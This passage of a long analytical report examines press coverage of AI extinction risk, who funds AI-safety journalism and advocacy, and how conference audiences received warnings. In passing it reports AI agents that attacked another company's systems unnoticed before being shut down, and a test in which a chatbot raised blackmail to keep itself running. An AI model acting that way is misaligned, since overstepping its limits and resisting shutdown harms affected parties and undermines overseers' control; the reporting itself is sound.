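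In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software developer, made a similar complaint about the coverage. He pointed out that when Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk at 10%, journalists and other non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate. Hubinger is an expert on how models behave in tests, which is relevant, but nobody is an expert in predicting extinctions.

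Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was harsher about Hinton's figure of 10% to 20%. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that it was not based on science or research, and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had turned out wrong. That is an exaggeration, but Hinton did say in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better, and hospitals still need them. Huang also has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. His interest is at least as large as that of anyone at Anthropic, so a story that mentions Amodei's shares should also disclose it.

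Hinton replied in the Guardian interview that he was not predicting a particular event. He said that you would not get on a bus if somebody told you it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that his number was meant to show that the risk was serious, even though nobody knew exactly how serious. People do use such numbers this way in conversation, but a passenger would believe the figure about the bus because buses crash often enough for someone to count. There is no such count for the risk Hinton described, so a newspaper could leave out the number and report that he is very worried.

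Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to low estimates too. If nobody has special evidence, the superforecasters' 0.38% is no better founded than Hubinger's 10%, and a sceptic who quotes it against him is making the same mistake. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgment either, because an editor who leaves the story off the front page has still decided that the risk is small.

### How reporters questioned the people who warn

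Victoria Derbyshire's questions to Hinton on Newsnight were better than her famous "Oh my God" suggests. According to the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026), she asked how AI could kill everyone. Hinton said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating. She said she did want to know and asked for one example, and he mentioned biological viruses, cyber attacks and chaos caused "just by talking to people".

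Derbyshire pressed Hinton until he gave viewers an answer they could examine, though it was a list rather than an explanation. She did not ask in that exchange where the 10% came from, which was the more important question because Hinton was on the programme to say whether Hubinger's number was reasonable. He might have said that it was a feeling, as he more or less told the Guardian later, and viewers would have known how much weight to give the number.

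More than a year earlier, Allison Morrow of CNN had asked for the basis of a different forecast. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In a column called *The 'white-collar bloodbath' is all part of the AI hype machine*, Morrow pointed out that he had offered no research to support that figure and that he ran a company selling the technology. She suggested that people would find it strange if the head of a soft-drinks firm announced that its product was about to ruin the economy.

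Her column did not show that Amodei was wrong, though the headline, taken literally, might suggest that it had. But she chose a good claim to question, because a forecast about jobs comes with a deadline and governments publish employment figures every month. By 2030 anyone will be able to check whether half of those jobs have gone. If a forecast that everyone will be dead by 2036 comes true, nobody will be alive to confirm it. Reporters can still learn something about a speaker's judgment by checking the predictions that do fall due.

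The New York Times asked its readers for questions and received nearly 1,000. Three reporters replied, and Enikos relayed some of their answers in Greek. The reporters wrote that scenarios such as an AI starting a nuclear war were extremely hypothetical, and that people who warn of extinction often give few specific examples. They also distinguished what agents can do now, such as send emails and write code, from acting with a will of their own. Much of the September coverage did not separate present abilities from forecasts this carefully.

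However, one of their reassurances was too simple. They wrote that people can switch an agent off like any other program when it does something unwanted, but people have to notice the behavior first. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages in May and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Shutting down the test worked, but the company did not start until 19 July because nobody had known before then that it was necessary.

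The Guardian's reporters also tested some claims better than others. When a reader wanted to know how AI would actually kill him, they gave a concrete reason for doubt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulism and anthrax in Tokyo and failed for practical reasons, and AI may not remove those obstacles. They also complained that industry warnings relied on a few incidents with cherry-picked details. But when a reader asked whether the companies were preparing the public for a stock-market crash, the same reporter who had defended the agents replied that "maybe the doomy vibes will help a potential share offering". She hedged, but she offered no more evidence for this suggestion than Hubinger had for his number.

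The Associated Press's reporting on METR was less exciting but much more useful for deciding whom to believe. Its reporters explained that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. They reported that Anthropic had invited METR in shortly before Anthropic's share sale and had redacted the results. They described METR's finding, its reasons for thinking it might have overstated the speed-up, and which parts outsiders could not check. Later versions of the story added McCandlish's reply.

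Stories about the break-in were strongest when they quoted people with no stake in either company's reputation. Scientific American quoted researchers who wanted OpenAI to disclose more, including Hobbhahn, who thought OpenAI was lucky that its agents hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. Independent sources are hard to find, though, because METR relies on AI companies for access and many outside experts used to work for them. Critics also have positions to defend. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* criticised "hundreds of breathless headlines" and used both August reports to argue against them, which is a better way to be sceptical than guessing at motives.

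Following up takes more time than the rest, and the daily news gives reporters little reason to do it. The July account of agents that did not know they were hacking had already spread when the August reports contradicted it, and many of its readers will never have seen those reports. Reporters had another chance to follow up in November, when McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks and explain where it stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had rewritten in February. Cotra had read METR's findings alongside that policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". A reporter could find out whether the company agreed with her and, if so, what it did next, without taking a view on extinction.

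## Who pays to spread the warnings and who pays to oppose them

Reporting a story for months is expensive, and some of the money for AI reporting now comes from donors who also fund the AI-safety movement. Critics of the movement cite those donors when they argue that the warnings are an organised campaign.

### The case that it is a campaign

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media researcher who wrote *The Techlash*, traces the 2023 headlines about the end of humanity to two overlapping movements. These are the rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. She credits three donors with the spread of "hundreds of organizations" devoted to existential risk from AI: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried,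 since convicted of fraud.

Such a network can work without anyone giving orders. A donor who thinks AI may kill everyone can pay a researcher to study the danger, a charity to publicise the findings, a think tank to draft a law and a reporter to cover all three. All four may be sincere, but a reader who sees them agree will take them for independent sources and has no easy way to learn that they share a donor. Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in a pro-industry newsletter, argues that when experts agree, politicians need to find out if they are hearing "three judgments or one benefactor three times over".

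Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to say who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. This is a reasonable request, and she does not ask them to reject the warnings. But her article also contains a rival explanation for the headlines. A Guardian writer told his followers that his piece on the worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as the one on the best cases. If fear attracts that many more readers, editors have a reason to publish the warnings even without a billionaire's support.

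The timing also fits her theory poorly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the movement's donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, mostly on persuading elite institutions. Most of the spending on reporters and video-makers came after the 2023 headlines. Still, the donors may have helped cause those headlines indirectly, by supporting the researchers and charities that reporters quoted.

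### The Tarbell Center

The dispute over journalism is mostly about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its main programme pays early-career reporters up to $70,000 for a year, including nine months in a newsroom. The host newsrooms, which have included the Guardian, Bloomberg, TIME, The Verge and NBC News, don't have to pay the reporter's salary. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. The intake rose from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell also makes grants for single reporting projects and owns Transformer, the publication that called Yudkowsky and Soares's book a chore to read.

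In October 2026 Tarbell started making much larger grants to news organisations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, says that it plans grants of between $50,000 and $500,000, and that its earlier ones ranged from $1,000 to $20,000. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $480,000 went to "Machine Gods", an NPR video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR got another $250,000 for its "Power and Influence" desk. When NPR (2026) announced the podcast, Roose complained that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying".

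Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Amuse on X, citing a public index of grants, puts the foundation's total giving to Tarbell at $23.1 million, including $16.8 million in February 2026. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute had each given between $100,000 and $1 million by late 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists a donor from outside the movement's usual funders, the foundation of the economist Robert Shiller and his wife.

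Amuse on X says that Tarbell refuses donations from the frontier labs but accepts them from people who own shares in those labs. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. People with a stake in one lab are therefore helping to pay for reporting on its competitors, which is a reasonable concern even if neither man has ever read a fellow's draft.

Tarbell is not neutral about AI either. It argues on its fundraising page that newsrooms will probably fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists are sceptical about large-scale risks. It wants AI reported with at least the urgency of climate change. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is more cautious. It says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that will radically reshape it, and that nobody at Transformer claims to know how likely this is. These views are much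 milder than Yudkowsky's, and Tarbell's list of possible dangers includes mass unemployment as well as loss of control. Still, a reporter who thought the whole subject overblown might not expect to get funding from Tarbell.

Crosson says nobody at Tarbell touches the stories. He describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company, fellows take direction from editors there and not from Tarbell. Roose said Newton's newsletter had worked with Tarbell without interference.

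*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in The Dossier, says that this defence misses the point, because whoever decides which pitches are worth thousands of dollars has used editorial power before anyone has written a word. Amuse on X compares Tarbell to a bouncer, who doesn't tell people what to wear inside but decides who gets in. This is a good argument that the firewalls don't address, since they protect reporters only after Tarbell has chosen them.

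It is harder to establish that Tarbell chooses people because they are alarmed about AI. The Amuse on X article reports that its writer applied for a grant and was turned down, as was every journalist the writer knew who was neutral or favourable towards AI. But it does not give their number, or the share of all applicants Tarbell turns down. The judges of Tarbell's individual grants are a mixed group. According to Creative Writing News, they include an editor at the Wall Street Journal and Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes with approval on the failings of technology journalism. They also include Transformer's editor, who works for Tarbell, and Newton, whose show has now received Tarbell money from a different fund.

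The Dossier's headline figure, an average of more than $7,600 for each article Tarbell supports, is less lavish than it sounds. It would pay a reporter earning $70,000 a year for less than six weeks, and an investigation can easily take longer.

### What NBC and TIME told their readers

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups mentioned in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection. OpenAI was right that readers should have known, but Crosson correctly replied that the company had not addressed the story's findings.

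The argument over TIME's September 2026 cover story is less clear. Townhall, a conservative website, alleged that two of the story's three writers, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, were affiliated with Tarbell and that TIME had not said so. It reproduced an X post in which Jordan Schachtel claimed that Tarbell was funding both men. Schachtel also writes The Dossier, so these two attacks on Tarbell are not independent either. Townhall printed no reply from TIME or Tarbell.

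Tarbell's fundraising page confirms Booth's connection by listing him among the fellows it placed at TIME, but it does not show that Tarbell was still paying him. On 31 August, two weeks before the cover appeared, TIME (2026) told its employees that Booth, who had joined in 2024, was becoming a staff writer. This suggests that he was on TIME's payroll by then, though the memo does not mention Tarbell or who had paid him before. Tarbell has funded 12-month extensions for some fellows, so its payments could have continued well after his original placement. Perrigo is not on Tarbell's page, but the page gives only examples.

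Crosson's general answer on disclosure is that newsrooms must mention the fellowship on a reporter's author page, according to Amuse on X, which cites an interview he gave Fox News in August. But people who buy the print magazine don't see that page. TIME could easily have printed a line saying that one of the writers had been a Tarbell fellow.

Its absence is not evidence that donors ordered the cover. Naomi Nix, the third writer, had arrived from the Washington Post a month earlier. TIME also had commercial reasons to make AI prominent, since the August memo announced plans for a daily AI newsletter and a conference in Washington for AI leaders. The magazine and the donors are also linked through Naina Bajekal, TIME's former executive editor, who became Coefficient Giving's director of communications. She told Tani that the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions".

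### Paying for videos

People who make videos for YouTube and TikTok usually have no editor to limit a sponsor's influence on their work. The Future of Life Institute began funding them in 2025 and had supported 30 projects by April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer described the practice. The institute's application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society. This requirement influences content more directly than Tarbell's rules allow, though a creator could meet it with videos about automation at work, without mentioning extinction.

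ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for videos on other people's channels because its own had almost no audience. Everything it posted on its YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid a YouTuber to collaborate on received 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme run by Hank Green, which got 1.8 million views.

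ControlAI paid to reach Green's audience, but he evidently did not share its view. He told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel without a sponsor. Some of the videos the groups paid for dealt with the speed of AI progress or odd behaviour in existing systems, and did not discuss the worst forecasts.

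A creator whose income depends on views has a reason to choose the more frightening word, whether or not a charity is paying. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a test in which one of Anthropic's chatbots raised the possibility of using blackmail to keep itself running. Few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, relying on a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

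### The firm that helped Coxon

Nathan Lambert suspected that safety groups had helped to spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post, but offered no evidence. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, later found some evidence that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances and had tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, the evidence came from two people familiar with the matter and an email.

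Having a publicist is common, and a sincere person with a hundred interview requests may need one. Coxon's answer to Bret Baier of Fox News is a bigger problem. Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and Coxon replied, "Not at all". That was misleading if the firm was already arranging his interviews, though he may have thought Baier was asking who wrote or planned the post. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

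The report does not establish that anyone invented the warning or told him what to say. The attempt to book an interview the day after the post could reflect a campaign planned for weeks, or a firm offering to help once the post had taken off. The summary doesn't identify who paid. The firm's client list is poor evidence of a single message, because it has included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid responsibility.

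Townhall adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme connected to Moskovitz. If so, he had links to the movement's donors four years before he resigned. But the scholarship can hardly have been payment for a post about a company he had not yet joined.

### The money on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have put much of their money into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Super PACs are US committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on political campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That November its advocacy arm announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national framework. Meta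 has also backed super PACs, and David Sacks has started one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the industry's super PACs call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

AI companies also give money to news organisations. OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million programme to help local newspapers use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI promised $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits for its software, in *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*. The largest sums are for permission to use articles. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*, an opinion piece, puts OpenAI's agreement with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years and argues that such deals make newsrooms depend on an industry they are supposed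 to examine. The Dossier makes a similar complaint about Tarbell.

Companies can also pay directly for a friendly message. Viewers of the seventy-odd television commercials about AI that Serazio studied knew they were watching paid messages. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business, and promised that the hosts would keep their editorial independence. Tarbell makes the same promise to its fellows, but an owner can still influence a programme by choosing its presenters, just as a funder can influence coverage by choosing reporters.

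| What the money is for | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell's fund for newsrooms and AI reporting projects | $10 million by the end of 2027 | October 2026 | Tani |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to Tarbell | $23.1 million | 2023 to February 2026 | Amuse on X, citing a grant index |
| Future of Life Institute's payments to video-makers | $100,000 a month, planned | April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
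| Leading the Future's election spending | More than $100 million pledged | August 2025 | The group's launch announcement |
| Advertising by its advocacy arm | $10 million, planned | November 2025 | The group's announcement |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's local news programme | $10 million | October 2024 | Axios |
| OpenAI's licence to use News Corp articles | Up to $250 million over five years | 2024 | The Contrarian |

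These rows should not be added up. Part of Coefficient Giving's money may pay for Tarbell's new fund, so adding the first two could count it twice. The other rows pay for different things: the News Corp deal buys something OpenAI wants for its products, and a super PAC advertises for candidates rather than hiring reporters. Still, Tarbell's new fund, at about $8 million a year, is small next to the News Corp deal or the super PAC Leading the Future, which started with at least ten times as much.

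Critics sometimes quote a much larger figure for the movement. Townhall says that Moskovitz's network is preparing to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety, policy and advocacy in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a rough guide for people seeking grants, does estimate that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion to AI safety that year, up from $400 million in 2025. But this covers all its work on the subject, including research, so the whole sum is not comparable with the industry's election spending.

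The two sides also overlap. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The same guide projects that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million that year for work including biosecurity and model safety. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer there was a real risk of people in the movement being "too cozy with AI companies". A separate coalition of foundations fits neither the "doomer" nor the "industry" label. It plans to raise more than $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as labour, education and democracy, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.

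### What the money can explain

Funding can change what readers see even if every story is accurate and no reporter takes instructions from a funder. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 stories about AI a month, half about dangers and half about benefits. If a donor pays for another reporter, who writes five accurate stories a month about dangers, the share about dangers rises from 50% to 60%. If an AI company instead pays for five accurate stories about useful software, the share falls to 40%.

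Whether the new reporter corrected the balance or spoiled it depends on how serious the danger is, and the donor's accounts can't settle that.

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. But many of its examples were about deepfakes, cheating, bias and data centres' energy use, which critics of extinction talk want the press to cover. It also found a few positive stories. The review didn't compare the fellows with other reporters, so it can't show that the funding made a difference. Any reporter covering AI in 2025 would probably have written about most of these things.

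Amuse on X has the same difficulty with its count of fellows who covered a controversy about Nvidia's Jensen Huang in November 2026. It found seven with bylines or credits in four days. Tarbell had 24 fellows at the time, by the newsletter's own figure, and most AI reporters would want to write about the head of the world's leading maker of AI chips. The count would be more useful if it were compared with how many unfunded AI reporters covered the controversy and what they said.

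Marius Hobbhahn, the AI-safety researcher who commented on the Hugging Face break-in, wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that its reporters had usually read the paper they were asking about, made fewer factual errors than most, and asked critical questions. He was recommending a $10,000 donation and belongs to the movement, so he is not a disinterested judge. Tani also credits the fellows with newsworthy scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but he thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, because trust in the press is already so low.

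A proper study would compare how often fellows and their colleagues on the same desks mentioned extinction, whom they quoted and how many corrections their stories needed. Existential risk appeared in about 7% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied. If the figure for fellows were 30%, the critics would have a strong case that the money affects coverage, but they would still have to show separately that the stories were wrong. Townhall itself concedes that the funding does not necessarily mean the concerns are unfounded.

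The same caution applies to money from AI companies. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, can earn up to $50 million a year from OpenAI. But the Journal broke the story of Coxon, who accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

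## How conference audiences have received the warnings

Three audiences met in the same week of November 2026. On Monday the 9th, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI systems taking control of the world within three years. On Thursday, founders and investors in San Francisco were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale. On Friday, European Union leaders met in Dublin, mostly to discuss how to catch up with America and China. The moods differed in large part because the organisers had invited very different people.

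### Meetings of the worried

The movement's main public event from 2006 to 2012 was the Singularity Summit. Its speakers included Ray Kurzweil, who was hopeful about superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky, who feared it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was sceptical of Kurzweil's forecasts, spoke at the first summit. High attendance was therefore poor evidence that the audience shared Yudkowsky's fears.

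The Future of Life Institute kept reporters out of its January 2015 meeting because it wanted researchers to speak candidly. About 70 of them met for three days at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Popular Science reported that the institute told no journalists beforehand and would not provide a complete list of guests afterwards. The guests did not all agree. One of them, Bart Selman, said people who had worked on AI for 20 or 30 years understood the difficulty of scaling it up better than newcomers did. A reporter in the room might have heard that disagreement, but the press had only the open letter, which people on both sides could sign.

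The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, admits reporters but restricts what they can print. It began in 2024 with 220 people, and Pariser wrote in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that about 350 attended a year later. The participant list that the Golden Gate Institute for AI published for October 2026 included a congressman, the leader of an alignment team at Anthropic and a Washington Post technology reporter. By default, guests could repeat what they heard but could not name the speaker or the speaker's employer.

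*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a sunny, chatty gathering with an undercurrent of dread "bordering on panic". One laboratory employee told the conference that the moment was roughly like December 2019, when something strange was happening elsewhere that nobody could yet interpret. A friend at a major laboratory told Pariser that the companies had plans for controlling AI for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that. Readers can't tell which companies these two people work for or whether they own shares, so they can't weigh their motives. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, spoke under her own name and was more measured. She thought a basic form of superintelligence might be five to ten years away.

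Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, found people at the same conference terrified but "in good spirits", hopeful because the public and Washington had started to pay attention. In an informal poll, guests marked their forecasts with pins on posters. Most expected an AI to train a better successor by itself within two years, and many within six months. But they disagreed widely about what sort of future would follow, and a good number expected AI to be a normal technology. The average rating of how much AI would matter, on a ten-point scale, was slightly lower than in 2025. Mowshowitz, who thinks catastrophe more likely than not, was dismayed. He had to correct the first count because it had probably included spare pins.

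Some well-known journalists came away impressed. After the first Curve conference, Casey Newton wrote a piece criticising AI skepticism, which is excerpted in OODA Loop's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. His co-host Kevin Roose said the conference "felt like an event where history was happening", and the organisers quoted him in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) to advertise the next one. They also promised "a curated group", so the journalists who attended may have been more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

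Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a public-radio reporter's visit to a humbler event that October. Dony Christie, a community organiser, held a picnic in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping that their staff might "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came. One thought better cybersecurity would help a lot, while another, who had protested outside OpenAI for over a month, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. Marketing does not easily explain the decision of another attendee, who had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a safety fellowship at a third of the salary.

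### Government summits

Extinction risk was most prominent at the first of the international summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain called it the AI Safety Summit, and 28 countries, including America and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though it did not mention extinction. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, widened the subject in a speech in London on the opening day. When an old man loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not existential for him?

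AI safety had become less prominent by February 2025, when France held the AI Action Summit in Paris. Harris's successor, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI, America and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. A year later, India named its summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit, organised it around "people, planet and progress", and held a trade exhibition alongside it. Loss of control still came up at both meetings, because an international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley covered it. But the hosts and many of their guests wanted investment, and the new American administration was hostile to regulation, so the subject's lower priority is poor evidence that officials had examined the danger and found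 it smaller.

According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), the Dublin meeting in November 2026 was the first EU summit of national leaders devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, gave the opening session to two outside speakers. He asked Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, to talk about competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton to talk about society, security and international governance.

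Hinton had attended Christiano's lectures that week and found it "terrifying" to hear that AI might overtake people within 18 months. He had previously said ten years. He said he would tell the leaders on Friday, "And we'll see how they react." A prime minister who heard the 18-month figure from a Nobel laureate might have taken it for a second expert's estimate, although Hinton was repeating Christiano's.

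### Research conferences

In *My hobby*, Leo Gao, who blogs as nablatheta, describes stopping people at NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences, and asking what AGI stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 63% knew. Others frowned or guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence". Even if Gao had chosen people at random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 77% with so small a sample. Some may also have known the idea by another name in their own language. Gao repeated the poll with 115 people in 2025.

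The result suggests that a person can build a career in machine learning without following a debate that was on the front pages by 2026. It doesn't show that people who can't say what an abbreviation stands for have rejected the extinction argument. Questionnaires can leave a different impression. *Survey of NLP Researchers* found that 58% of the language-software researchers it surveyed agreed that understanding the potential of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a priority for their field.

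Researchers who worry about superintelligent AI often meet separately. More than 300 of them attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) just before that year's NeurIPS. The main conference is too large for its attendees to share a single reaction to the warnings. For December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, so two reporters covering the same conference could describe opposite reactions.

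Other researchers expect AGI but look forward to it. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of the more than 200 people registered for a 2011 conference on AGI answered a questionnaire. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would benefit humankind. The conference series is still running. AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) quotes its co-founder Ben Goertzel saying there had "never been such an exciting time" to work towards AGI. The programme included talks on ethics and an Investor Day, and Gary Marcus was among the speakers.

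Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 3% of whom think AI will probably kill everyone. Those 300 could fill a conference the size of The Curve, and a reporter there would hear about little else. A second reporter who interviewed 20 researchers picked at random from the whole field would have about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of meeting none of them. Both reporters could accurately report what they heard without knowing how common the view was.

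Conference anecdotes are better evidence about particular people than about audiences. At The Curve, Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself, which matters even if few of his colleagues agree. To compare audiences, someone would have to ask randomly chosen people at NeurIPS, The Curve and an investors' summit the same question, and report how many refused to answer.

### Trade fairs and investors' summits

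At business gatherings, company heads discuss the dangers of AI in front of people they hope will buy it or invest in it. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis spoke on a panel called "The Day After AGI" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace might be good for society. Technology companies had rented shopfronts along Davos's main street to entertain clients.

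The mix of warnings and commerce is plainer in the advance publicity for a trade fair in Singapore. SuperAI (2026) listed Max Tegmark, who circulated the 2015 open letter, first among speakers who included a member of OpenAI's start-ups team and someone from product finance at Anthropic. The organisers expected 10,000 attendees and more than 100 exhibitors, and OpenAI was backing a $100,000 prize for start-ups. Safety appeared in the last of six themes, alongside governance, jobs and the public sector. The organisers evidently saw no conflict between featuring a famous critic of the AI race and running a trade fair, though a press release can't show how the audience received him.

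Investors gathered in San Francisco on 12 November for the Cerebral Valley AI Summit. Newcomer, the newsletter behind the event, polled the audience and found that 80% thought the AI industry was in a bubble, while nearly everyone was optimistic about Anthropic's share sale. Speakers mostly stressed commercial or political dangers, such as the cost of computing power and the chance that a few laboratories would monopolise AI. According to Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin called this concentration the industry's biggest risk. His warning was not about extinction, and it also helps promote his new company, which sells models that businesses can own and improve themselves.

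Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, told the summit that industry leaders should talk less about job losses and more about "abundance". He evidently thought gloomy forecasts were bad for business, which is slight evidence against the theory that fear sells AI. The journalists who reported all this had a commercial interest of their own. Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* recruited sponsors and advertised that guests had raised nine-figure sums through connections made at earlier summits. The newsletter is a useful source for what investors said, but that interest makes it unlikely to criticize the selling.

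### Christiano in Toronto

Christiano was hard to classify as a speaker. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His three talks were that year's Hinton Lectures, run by a safety charity that Hinton co-founded. Wiblin (2026) published the text in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano said nobody could use a model to calculate the risk of an AI takeover, and that any figure was a subjective opinion. He thought the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he hoped and expected that companies would not do so. He then said he thought that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

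The remark is less extreme than it sounds, because the most likely cause of death can still be improbable. Suppose cancer would otherwise kill a quarter of the audience, more than any other cause. AI would overtake it if the chance of dying in an AI accident were just over 20%, because cancer would then kill only a quarter of the remaining 80%, or just under 20% of the audience. Christiano also didn't say when these deaths would happen.

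Reporters handled the sentence with varying care. In Newsweek, Gibbs (2026) quoted it in full, but the headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, applied it to every reader. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* told Romanians that many people would probably die this way in the near future, but also reported Marcus's view that there is no credible short-term route to extinction. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) included Christiano's conditions and his admission that the numbers were opinions. In Poland, Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) said that the natural reaction was to roll one's eyes, but that this speaker's background made him worth hearing.

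Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, dropped the words "I think" and wanted to ask why such people kept building "the death machine". Dellinger also noted that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits, and that urgency helps raise money. That is a fair point about the field, but it doesn't fit Christiano well, because at a press briefing in October he had put his own research charity's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

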